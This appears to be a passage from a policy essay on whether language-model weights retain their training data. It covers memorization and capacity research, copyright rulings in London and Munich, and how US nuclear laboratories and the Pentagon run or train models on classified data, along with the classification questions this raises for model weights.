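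The plea is therefore weak precedent for classifying source code. Prosecutors were willing to treat a solver without an input deck as national defence information, and Lee accepted the charge in return for his release. No jury decided whether the department had classified Code G correctly, or whether a file marked PARD was legally Restricted Data before anyone reviewed it. The department had already ordered the laboratories to eliminate PARD by June 30, 2002, and Los Alamos and Livermore had asked for that much time to classify what they had accumulated.

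## How much of its training data a model's weights hold

The reviewers of Wen Ho Lee's archives could open and read each file. Nobody can inspect a model's weights this way, because they are billions of numbers influenced by the training documents, not the documents themselves. On average, the weights hold a tiny fraction of the training text. But researchers have recovered a whole novel almost word for word from one widely used model, so the average is a poor guide to any particular document. Showing that a text is in the weights is also much easier than showing that it isn't.

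### How training turns documents into weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The weights start as random numbers, so the first predictions are useless. The training program takes a passage from a document, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have made that token more probable. It then changes all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with more text.

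Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The pressure in the left half of the tube was 1.0", and treat "1.0" as a single token. Early in training, the model might assign "1.0" a probability of 1 in 1,024 based on the preceding words. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 10 bits in base 2. If training raises the probability to 1 in 2, the error falls to 1 bit. Changes to the weights account for the 9-bit drop, but no single weight contains the number 1.0, and the weights that help predict it also help predict other sentences.

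The programmer who adjusted a drag constant until the solver gave 0.83 was fitting one constant to one measurement. Training a large language model is much the same, but it fits billions of weights to trillions of tokens. Most of the fitting improves the model's predictions of text in general, including grammar, arithmetic and widely repeated facts. Some of it is memorization, which improves only the predictions of particular documents.

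### What counts as memorization

Early studies looked for memorization by getting models to produce their training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) recovered about 600 verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some of them containing people's names and contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) recovered more than 10,000 from ChatGPT, although OpenAI had trained it to behave as a helpful assistant and not to recite documents. Later work found more extractable text in larger models and among passages repeated in the training data, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts.

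*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorize 0.1 to 10 percent of their training sequences. Differences between models explain some of that range, and differences in method probably explain a good deal more. For example, a test that checks only a model's most likely answer misses text that the model would produce on one attempt in ten.

A model can produce a text without having memorized it. A chatbot will repeat almost any sentence on request, even one that was not in its training data, and a model can complete a sum correctly without having seen it before. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues for a matched comparison, in which researchers run the same test on training text and on similar text that the model has never seen. If the success rates are equal, the successes are not evidence of memorization.

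For anyone guarding a secret, wrongly concluding that a model's weights don't contain it is more dangerous than wrongly concluding that they do. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* points out that a failed extraction does not show that the text is absent, because another method might have succeeded. A reviewer who tries a thousand questions without getting a secret number therefore has only weak evidence that the weights don't contain it.

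### Capacity in bits per weight

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, approached the question through compression, which doesn't require the model to recite anything. A text to which a model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits by somebody who has the model. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that predicts this kind of text well in general:

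$$\text{memorized bits} = H(x \mid \text{reference}) - H(x \mid \text{reference and trained model}),$$

where H is the number of bits needed to store the text x. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of one in a million, the sentence takes about 20 bits. If the trained model gives it one in a thousand, it takes about 10, and the trained model has memorized the other 10. The answer to an arithmetic problem would hardly count, since a good reference model can also predict it.

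To find the most a model could hold, the researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no grammar or facts to learn and can only be memorized. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. The amount a model stored rose as they added strings and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. Across models of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight.

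That figure is a fair summary of these experiments. With 16-bit weights, the average was 3.51 bits per weight, individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, and a line fitted through the results gave 3.64. Storing the weights at 32 bits doubled the file size but raised the average only to 3.83. All of these are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the strings. One caption in the paper gives the capacity of the 6.86-million-weight model as 23.9 MB, which must mean megabits, because 23.9 megabytes would be 28 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits each weight occupied.

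It is less clear how far the figure of 3.6 bits per weight applies to other models. A model with 70 billion weights is about ten thousand times larger than the largest in the table of capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. The lower end comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues on another family of small models, using random labels, and found only about 0.78 bits per weight. The results don't contradict each other, because storing random labels differs from storing random strings, but 3.6 is clearly not a universal constant.

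At any of these rates, a large model cannot hold most of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.002 bits per training token. When the researchers trained models on real text with every duplicate removed, the models memorized individual passages until they ran out of room, then began to rely more on general patterns. With enough data, passages from the training set became no easier to extract than passages outside it.

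Researchers can often tell whether a passage was in a model's training set by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well, a test called membership inference. In the same experiments, this test sometimes scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, even though the extraction rate was zero. Morris and colleagues predict that the test would do no better than guessing on an average document from the huge training sets of current models.

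### Books recovered from open-weight models

Real training sets contain many near-copies of the same text, and their effect is large. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from a collection called Books3. They computed the probability that a model would continue a passage with exactly the next 50 tokens of the book, which is the product of 50 separate probabilities:

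$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}.$$

Such products are normally minute. Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent, p is only about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent, and they also reported stricter thresholds. The table gives the share of two books that they could recover in pieces, first *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and then *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta:

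| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The researchers extracted a nearly perfect copy of the whole of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The model had also memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. On average, though, they could extract only about 0.6 percent of sequences from Books3, and they recovered less than 2 percent of most of the 200 books. The two Llama models in the table are almost the same size, so size does not explain the difference between them. The newer one trained on about ten times as much text, and the book may have appeared in that text more often.

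A model can hold a whole novel even if it holds little of its training data on average. A good language model can help compress English text to roughly one bit per character, so a novel of 450,000 characters needs about 56 kilobytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 70B has room for more than 30 gigabytes.

The controls make these results fairly convincing. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test with Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, they found nothing close to the threshold. In one of these books, the most probable exact continuation had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. From one Books3 book, they could extract only a few famous quotations, including passages from the King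 James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which presumably reached the model from other sources.

Phi 4's quotations suggest that leaving out one document may not keep a fact out of a model, because other documents may repeat it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes evidence that a model can piece together a memory even from texts that only partly overlap. Weapons documents aren't copied as widely as bestsellers, but a laboratory's archive may well contain the same fact in several places. The same dimension could appear in an input deck, in the output of every run that used it and in a report about the results.

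The survey also describes a proposed law that simple, predictable text is easier to memorize than text with a lot of randomness. Tables of measured values are closer to random text, so they may need more repetition before a model can reproduce them. But randomness does not prevent memorization, since the models in the capacity experiments stored completely random strings.

### How much an adapter could hold

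An organization that wants a model to deal with its own documents doesn't have to retrain every weight. It can freeze the original weights and train an adapter on the new material. In the commonest kind, low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the adapter changes a matrix of weights by adding the product of two thin matrices to it. If the original matrix takes d_in numbers and produces d_out, the thin matrices have sizes r by d_in and d_out by r. The number r is called the rank, and the adapter needs

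$$r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

new weights for each matrix that it changes.

A model with 80 layers might have a rank-16 adapter on two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices in each layer. The adapter adds 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights for each matrix, or about 42 million across all 160 matrices, which themselves contain 10.7 billion. At 3.6 bits per weight, the adapter could hold about 151 million bits, or 19 megabytes, which is about 2 percent of the 806 megabytes that Lee copied.

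It is an assumption that the figure of 3.6 bits per weight applies to an adapter. Morris and colleagues measured whole models they had trained from scratch, with every weight free to change. An adapter can change a matrix only in restricted ways, and it depends on the frozen weights around it. At the 0.78 bits per weight from the random-label experiment, the same adapter would hold about 4 megabytes. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the adapter file is 84 megabytes, which is the most it can hold.

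These megabytes also measure data after compression. The frozen model already predicts English well, so 151 million bits might be enough to store 150 million characters of ordinary prose. Numbers compress much less. A random decimal digit needs about 3.3 bits, so the same 151 million bits would hold about 45 million digits.

An adapter's capacity sets only an upper limit on what it holds. An adapter trained to answer in a certain style may contain almost nothing about any document, while one trained repeatedly on a small archive may contain a lot of it. Calculating capacity could still rule something out, since an adapter with room for only a hundred digits could not contain a long table. But an imaginary input deck of 500 four-digit numbers would need less than a kilobyte, and the adapter in the example has room for more than 20,000 such decks. Its small size is therefore no reason to think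 it contains no secrets, though this does not settle how it should be classified.

### Differential privacy

Instead of testing a finished model for secrets, a developer can limit what any one record is able to contribute during training. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by a single record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The guarantee is that for every set S of possible trained models,

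$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Here S could be the set of all models that complete a certain sentence correctly. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without the record has a one-in-a-million chance of completing the sentence correctly, a model trained with it has a chance of at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ, which developers choose to be extremely small. To keep within this limit, the training program caps each record's effect on every update and adds random noise to the sum of those effects.

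Google has trained a complete language model this way, VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025. The model has 1 billion weights, with ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When Google tested whether VaultGemma would continue passages from its training data, it detected no memorization. A failed extraction is normally weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized its data, but here the mathematics supports that conclusion. The method reduces quality, and Google described VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

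The guarantee covers one record at a time, and a record in VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a fact appears in ten sequences, the factor of e^ε applies ten times and becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million. Multiplying a probability of one in a million by that factor gives about 485. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, the inequality no longer rules out anything. Google acknowledged when it released VaultGemma that the model can generally provide a fact that many training sequences contain.

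This limit may be acceptable for medical records, because a patient's details often appear in only a few places and the developer can group them by patient. But a weapons fact may recur in many documents by different people, in different words and units. A laboratory could in principle treat every document that states the fact as part of one record, but it would first have to find them all, and then it might as well leave them out of the training data.

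### Do weights legally contain their training data?

Copyright and data-protection authorities have already had to decide whether a model's weights contain its training data. In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because the evidence indicated that the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom. The remaining claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", namely the model. Justice Joanna Smith held that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. She found that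 Stable Diffusion does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)", as quoted in Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*.

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training. ChatGPT produced them in response to very simple questions, and the court thought the texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the judges rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model. In passages translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the weights and that the details of how memorization works did not matter.

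The Munich and London rulings conflict in their general statements about weights, but the courts had different evidence and different legal questions, so the conflict is narrower than the direct contradiction described in The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The Munich court had the lyrics in evidence and asked whether the model could reproduce them. The London court asked whether the model had ever stored a copy, found that it had not, and then had to decide whether the model could still be an infringing copy. If Getty had shown a model reproducing most of a novel, an English judge might have found that the model stored a copy.

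The Munich court also considered the European exception that permits copying for text and data mining. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court accepted that the exception can cover assembling a training set, but not training the model itself. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court excluded training because lyrics left in the finished model no longer serve any analysis of data.

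*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post, criticizes this approach by noting that at 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights can hold about 450 megabytes, far less than its training data. This is a good argument against the claim that a model contains everything it trained on, but it doesn't show that a model can't contain nine songs, which would fit into a few kilobytes.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy" (High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). The judge called this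 a pure question of law, so the appeal may settle it without examining how much a model can memorize.

The European Union's highest court may also leave open whether weights are copies. Its first case on generative AI is a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a non-binding opinion of November 3, advised the court to disregard the questions on training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He added that, as a general rule, the text and data mining exception allows training on protected works unless the owners opt out, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. American courts have barely addressed whether weights are copies. Taylor Wessing notes that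 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case involving *Sandman Slim*, did not analyse it.

All these cases concern how an author expressed something. Szpunar stresses that publishers' rights do not extend to the facts in their articles, so a chatbot that reports those facts in new words may not infringe those rights. The Atomic Energy Act, however, protects the facts themselves, so a model that gave a secret dimension in different words and units would still reveal it. The tests in Munich and London could fail to detect that disclosure.

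Data protection law is a closer comparison because it protects information about people, whatever the wording. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, since the weights contain only relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious that December. It said in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through ordinary queries, intentionally or not, must be insignificant.

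| Authority | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| High Court, London | Has the model ever contained or stored a copy of the work? | No, for Stable Diffusion |
| Regional Court, Munich | Are the lyrics fixed in the weights so that the model can reproduce them? | Yes, for nine songs |
| European Data Protection Board | Is the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model insignificant? | Depends on the model |

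The board's test also puts the burden on the developer. GEMA had to show that particular lyrics came out of the model, and a handful of successful prompts was enough. Under the board's test, a developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to document why nobody is likely to get personal data out of it by any means they might reasonably use. The developer can cite failed extraction attempts and differential privacy as evidence, but has to consider attacks on the weights as well as questions typed into a chatbot.

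## How governments and laboratories handle models and classified data

American weapons laboratories already run language models on classified computers. Whether the weights come to contain classified information depends on how staff use the model, and news reports often fail to distinguish between three practices.

Suppose the secret is the measured shock position from the shock tube, 0.83. A scientist can type the number into a prompt and ask the model to help analyse it. She can also use retrieval, in which software searches a library of laboratory reports and adds the relevant passage to her prompt. Or the laboratory can train the model on its reports until it predicts "0.83" without having it in the prompt. In the first two cases, the secret is in the prompt, the answer and any saved records, but the weights don't change. In the third, the secret may be in the weights, and nobody can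 simply delete it from them.

### A commercial model on a classified computer

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, then move the machine to a classified network and share it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of the o3 model, according to Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Vox, April 2026). By August 28, o3 was running on the classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

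Keating says Venado moved to that network in August, but the move was probably earlier. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) describes the move as under way in mid-May, and the August announcement says only that it had happened "earlier this year".

OpenAI has not published the weights of o3, which are a valuable trade secret. That was reason enough to protect them, so the guards and briefcases don't show that the weights were classified.

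The fullest official account of the terms is an article in War on the Rocks by the administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme. The government laboratories have a licence for a commercial model, with guardrails configured for national security work. They run it on classified computers that aren't connected to outside networks, and only the US government receives the outputs. The administrator doesn't name the company, but writes that an industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos loading its model onto Venado, a description that fits OpenAI.

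A company that licenses a model normally keeps ownership of the weights and gives the customer a copy. The public accounts leave open whether OpenAI may take that copy back, whether Los Alamos must delete it when the licence ends, and whether Los Alamos may train it further.

If Los Alamos has only run the model, without training it further, its copy of the weights is still identical to the one OpenAI delivered and can't contain anything from the laboratory. Anyone with both files could confirm that they match by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from every bit of a file. A reviewer would still have to examine the drive before it left the building, because it may also hold prompts and answers. There would be little reason to take the weights out, since OpenAI has its own copy.

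If OpenAI changed the weights to configure the special guardrails, the government's copy differs from the commercial one. It would contain classified information only if OpenAI had used classified examples to make the change.

The administrator's main example of this practice is Aires Tide, a flight-test vehicle that is not itself a weapon. Engineers entered specifications for the vehicle and its payloads, and the model produced thousands of options. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, narrowed them down. The engineers then used the model to refine the design, and people made the final choice. Any classified specification would have entered through the prompts and could have appeared in the designs, so a derivative classifier would have to review the designs rather than the model.

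Livermore's computing centre partly avoids the question of ownership by using some models whose weights anyone can download. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) lists one such model as available in every zone of the centre's network, including the classified one. Each user also has $500 a year to spend on commercial models through an outside service, but may send them nothing more sensitive than controlled unclassified information (material that is sensitive but not classified). Classified prompts can only go to a model whose weights are on a classified computer, which is presumably why somebody had to carry o3's weights to Los Alamos.

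The military is doing the same on a larger scale. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on May 1, 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over safety restrictions on military use, was not among them. OpenAI describes its own agreement with the Pentagon as one for "deploying advanced AI systems in classified environments", and says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Deploying a model here means running it, which does not by itself put classified data into its weights.

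### Letting a model read documents

Westlund also describes a retrieval system at Livermore, which in April 2026 was available only for individual projects. One program extracts the text from a user's documents and cuts it into short passages. A second program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stores the lists in a database. When somebody asks a question, the system turns it into numbers the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives their text to the model along with the question.

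If a user asks "Where was the shock at time 0.2?", the database might return the sentence from the shock-tube reports that contains 0.83, which the model then uses to answer. Once the laboratory removes that report from the database, the same model can no longer find the number. The database needs as much protection as the reports because it holds passages copied from them.

Retrieval also lets a laboratory keep its existing access limits, such as the Sigma categories. Livermore's system checks each user's identity, and a similar system could search only the documents that the user is allowed to open. Some data may be unavailable to any such system. Keating saw magnetic tapes at Los Alamos with nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps them off any accessible network.

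A model that reads passages from five reports may still combine them into a statement found in none of the reports, and under the association rule that statement can be classified higher than the passages. A person can do this too, but more slowly.

### One model trained at three laboratories

Retrieval is of little use when the laboratory that has the documents can't share them. In the slides for *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, Carlson (2026) gives this as a reason to train a model instead. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore each have data useful to the others, and Carlson describes the aim as to "share the model without sharing the data".

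By December 2025 the three laboratories had used a method called federated learning to build a prototype model, Chandler (Sandia Lab News, *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, 2025). Each laboratory trains its own copy of the model on its own data. The laboratories then exchange the updated weights, average them into a single model and continue training from that model.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.500 at all three laboratories. After a round of training, it is 0.512 at Sandia, 0.497 at Los Alamos and 0.506 at Livermore. The average is 0.505, and all three begin the next round with that value. Every other weight is averaged the same way.

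Each laboratory keeps its documents but sends out model weights derived from them. The computer that averages the weights receives Sandia's 0.512 and already has the old value of 0.500, so anyone with access to that computer can work out that Sandia's documents moved this weight by 0.012. Together, the differences for all the weights contain whatever the model learned from Sandia in that round. That may be very little, or it may include whole passages, since weights can retain parts of their training text.

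Comparing the size of the data with the size of the model does not rule out memorization. Sandia's first set of its own data was about 150 million tokens, or roughly 600 megabytes of plain text. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights, one of the sizes the project uses, could hold about six times as much. Most of that capacity is probably taken up by what the model learned earlier, and the trial runs on public text went through their data only twice, which makes memorization less likely.

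Sandia seems aware of this. In its article, it says research will continue into ensuring that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". That might be enough for proprietary data, but it is not enough for Restricted Data, because a model that has learned a classified dimension can reveal it without repeating a sentence from the data. According to Carlson's slides, the datasets are hard to share "but the knowledge is useful", and with classified data that knowledge would be what needed protecting.

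The executives who run the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme at each laboratory signed a memorandum of understanding that covers data management and the transfer of weights. This suggests that they thought the weights should be controlled, but they may have been thinking of network security or proprietary data as much as classification. Sandia's article doesn't give the memorandum's terms.

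### Whether the prototype used classified data

Published descriptions of the project conflict on whether the laboratories trained the model on classified systems. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*, part of the documentation for the software that coordinated the training, says that they trained it across three "classified systems". Sandia's article does not say so, and quotes Si Hammond, an NNSA official, as saying that the agency "is going to need" the ability to train models on its classified datasets, which sounds like a plan for later.

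Carlson's slides are more specific. The laboratories first tested the method on about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers that authors had posted on the public site arXiv since January 2024. They split the papers three ways and compared the federated model with one trained on everything in one place. With 8 billion weights, training in one place took 45 hours, and federated training took 28, including any time spent waiting for a computer. The 70-billion-weight federated run was still in progress. The slides name three computers for these tests, and NVIDIA's page adds a fourth for the prototype:

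| Computer | Where it is | Network |
|---|---|---|
| RZAdams | Livermore | Unclassified |
| Hops | Sandia | Not stated |
| El Dorado | Sandia | Not stated |
| El Capitan | Livermore | Unclassified during testing, with a move to the classified side planned |

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* lists RZAdams under the unclassified network, and the laboratory's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list* (2024) calls it an unclassified supercomputer. The computers at each site connected to the coordinating server at Sandia through SSH tunnels, which are encrypted connections over an ordinary network. Agencies do not connect a classified computer directly to an unclassified one, so the weights in these tests almost certainly travelled over an unclassified network.

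El Capitan is weaker evidence for NVIDIA's version than it looks. The machine is now classified, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory kept it in an unclassified zone while users tested it, and the work on Chandler may date from then. None of the three computers in Carlson's timed tests is at Los Alamos, so the papers assigned to that laboratory probably went to a machine at Sandia. This was harmless because the papers were public, but it means the tests were partly a practice run.

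The laboratories also trained on a second dataset, labelled "actual data from three labs" in the slides. Carlson does not give its classification, but elsewhere describes the department's data as proprietary. The dataset was most likely unclassified but not public, and NVIDIA's page probably describes the system's intended use rather than how it had been used. But the title of a 2025 talk listed by NVIDIA also mentions classified systems, so there may have been a separate classified run that the slides omit.

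The laboratories intend to go further. The project aims to build large models for nuclear deterrence work across the three laboratories, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026) reports that a Sandia scientist gave a talk at a public exhibition on federated models for NNSA national security data. Carlson's team is also adapting its method to train models of partial differential equations, the kind that a hydrodynamics code solves.

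That work is for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The White House launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. The NNSA administrator writes that the mission will use the government's "unique classified datasets" and that the weapons stockpile is one of its priorities. The article does not identify which datasets the laboratories will train models on and which a model will only read.

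Keating writes that information from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests "is now training data for artificial intelligence". If this refers to o3, the weights of the copy on Venado would no longer match OpenAI's and might contain test results. But nothing else in the article suggests that anyone has trained o3 at Los Alamos. The sentence may refer to the much smaller models that laboratories also train, for example to imitate a slow simulation, or it may just mean that o3 can read the data.

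### The Pentagon's training plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The report's opening, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warns that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves".

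The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that training would take place in a data centre accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using classified data, officials would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

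These reports say who would own the data but not who would own the trained weights, which would contain both the company's trade secrets and the government's military secrets. Ownership would have little effect on classification, because the executive order covers information under the government's control as well as information it owns. Even if the contract assigned the weights to the company, the government could keep any secrets in them classified, and the company might never get its improved model back.

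The May 2026 agreements came about six weeks after the report. Martin describes them as agreements to deploy models, not to train them, so they are not evidence that training on classified data has begun.

### What the published rules say about weights

On March 30, 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification under the executive order, issued the first government-wide guidance on the subject. The short notice, *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026), forbids agency staff to enter classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to anything else not accredited for such information. It also tells agencies to consult their security and classification staff about what a given system can do, and to update their policies.

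The notice also sorts AI systems into types. An "open" system may change its outputs or internal parameters in response to new information. A "closed" system stays the same until its developers deliberately change it. A system that is open only on the inbound side can take in outside information without passing on what users tell it. These types don't match the three practices very well. Venado's copy of o3 is closed in that its weights stay fixed, but the notice also describes the outputs of closed systems as often deterministic, whereas language models usually generate text partly at random. The notice gives a pre-trained model with planned updates as an example of a closed system, although an update might consist of training it on secrets.

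The notice sets no rule for any of these types. It controls where classified information may be entered but does not cover how to mark a model trained on it. It is based on executive orders and the regulations under them, not on the Atomic Energy Act. It is therefore directly relevant to the Pentagon's surveillance reports, but the Department of Energy would have to issue any rule for weights trained on Restricted Data.

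The Department of Energy's policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, approved in December 2025, requires staff to follow the markings on any data they use to train a model, prompt it or create its output. If they are unsure whether the information is classified, they must ask a derivative classifier or another classification official before they use the tool. If controlled data turn up unexpectedly in an answer, the department's usual procedures for spills apply.

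One provision directly covers trained models, requiring the department to control who may use or train a model in a way "commensurate with the sensitivity of the data involved". This provision is about access and leaves open whether the weights themselves are classified, though a cautious official could read it as restricting a model trained on Secret data to people cleared to see such data. The requirement to follow markings on training data is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model must carry the same marking, or only that staff must handle the data properly while training the model.

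The policy may not apply to Chandler or to the copy of o3 on Venado. It exempts basic and applied research, and Chandler was a research prototype. It also exempts AI that forms part of a national security system, and the copy of o3 may well count as part of one. The policy leaves the department's contractors, which run all three weapons laboratories, under existing rules.

The Atomic Energy Act has no exception for AI. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that a model that puts together nuclear information from public sources would very probably be communicating Restricted Data. This is too confident, because the post relies on the *Progressive* case, which left the born-classified doctrine unsettled. The argument is stronger for a model a laboratory has trained on its own classified reports, since nobody doubts the status of those reports.

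The notice and the policy therefore contain no rule for classifying weights, but one may exist elsewhere. The department's classification guides are not public, and one of them may already have a topic on trained models. The memorandum between the three laboratories may also cover them, and the officials who accredit a classified computer can set their own conditions. Even if no guide mentions weights, the usual rule for potentially classified files requires the laboratory to protect the weights as at least Secret Restricted Data until the Director decides.

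## Which part of an AI model corresponds to which part of a weapons code

No public rule covers the classification of model weights, so an official who had to decide would probably look for the matching part of a weapons code. The better match for the weights is the code's calibration constants and fitted material tables, with the prompt as the input deck. A more obvious mapping treats the weights themselves as the deck. Both mappings are analogies with no official standing, but the choice matters because a laboratory can remove the deck from a code and publish the rest, but has no comparable way to remove from the weights what a model learned from one set of documents.

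### The simple mapping

The simple mapping pairs the solver with the architecture, the data library with the training data, and the input deck with the weights, but none of these pairs matches very well. The mapping does fit the common summary of nuclear secrecy, since developers have published many architectures, much training text comes from the open web, and companies guard their best weights.

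An architecture is a long series of arithmetic operations with blanks where the weights go. Like a solver, it does the computing and can serve many purposes. But a shock-tube solver conserves momentum because a programmer wrote that law into the source code, and a language model's architecture contains no such law. With random weights, the model produces random tokens. If a trained model can explain conservation of momentum, the explanation comes from its weights.

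The match between training data and a data library is worse. A solver needs its library whenever it runs, and without the table for air the shock-tube calculation stops at the first step. A model doesn't need its training data once training is over, so deleting the data would not change its answers. Training data are more like the experiments behind a library. The evaluator combined measurements of 2.00 and 2.20 and put 2.16 in the file, and the solver never used the measurements.

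In practice, the deck and the weights have little in common except that their owners guard both closely. A user writes a new deck for each problem, while the weights stay the same from one question to the next. A physicist can read a deck and translate it for another program, but nobody can read weights that way, and they don't work in a different architecture. Companies usually guard the weights of commercial models for financial reasons. Those reasons wouldn't justify classifying the weights, because the Department of Energy's Part 1045 forbids classifying information as Restricted Data to restrain competition.

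### The rival mapping

Weights have more in common with calibration constants, because training is a kind of calibration. Suppose the position of the shock depends on the drag constant k as

$$x = 0.85 - 0.5k,$$

and the laboratory has measured 0.83. A training program could start with k = 0 and repeatedly move k in the direction that reduces the squared error, (x − 0.83)². With a step size of 1, k goes from 0 to 0.02, then 0.03, then 0.035, and ends up at 0.04, the value that the programmer found by trial and error. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, writes that weights "encode what a model has learned", and 0.04 encodes the measured position in much the same way.

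| Part of an AI model | Simple mapping | Rival mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Solver | Solver without its fitted constants |
| Training data | Data library | Experiments behind the constants and tables |
| Weights | Input deck | Calibration constants and fitted tables |
| Prompts and retrieved documents | No counterpart | Input deck |
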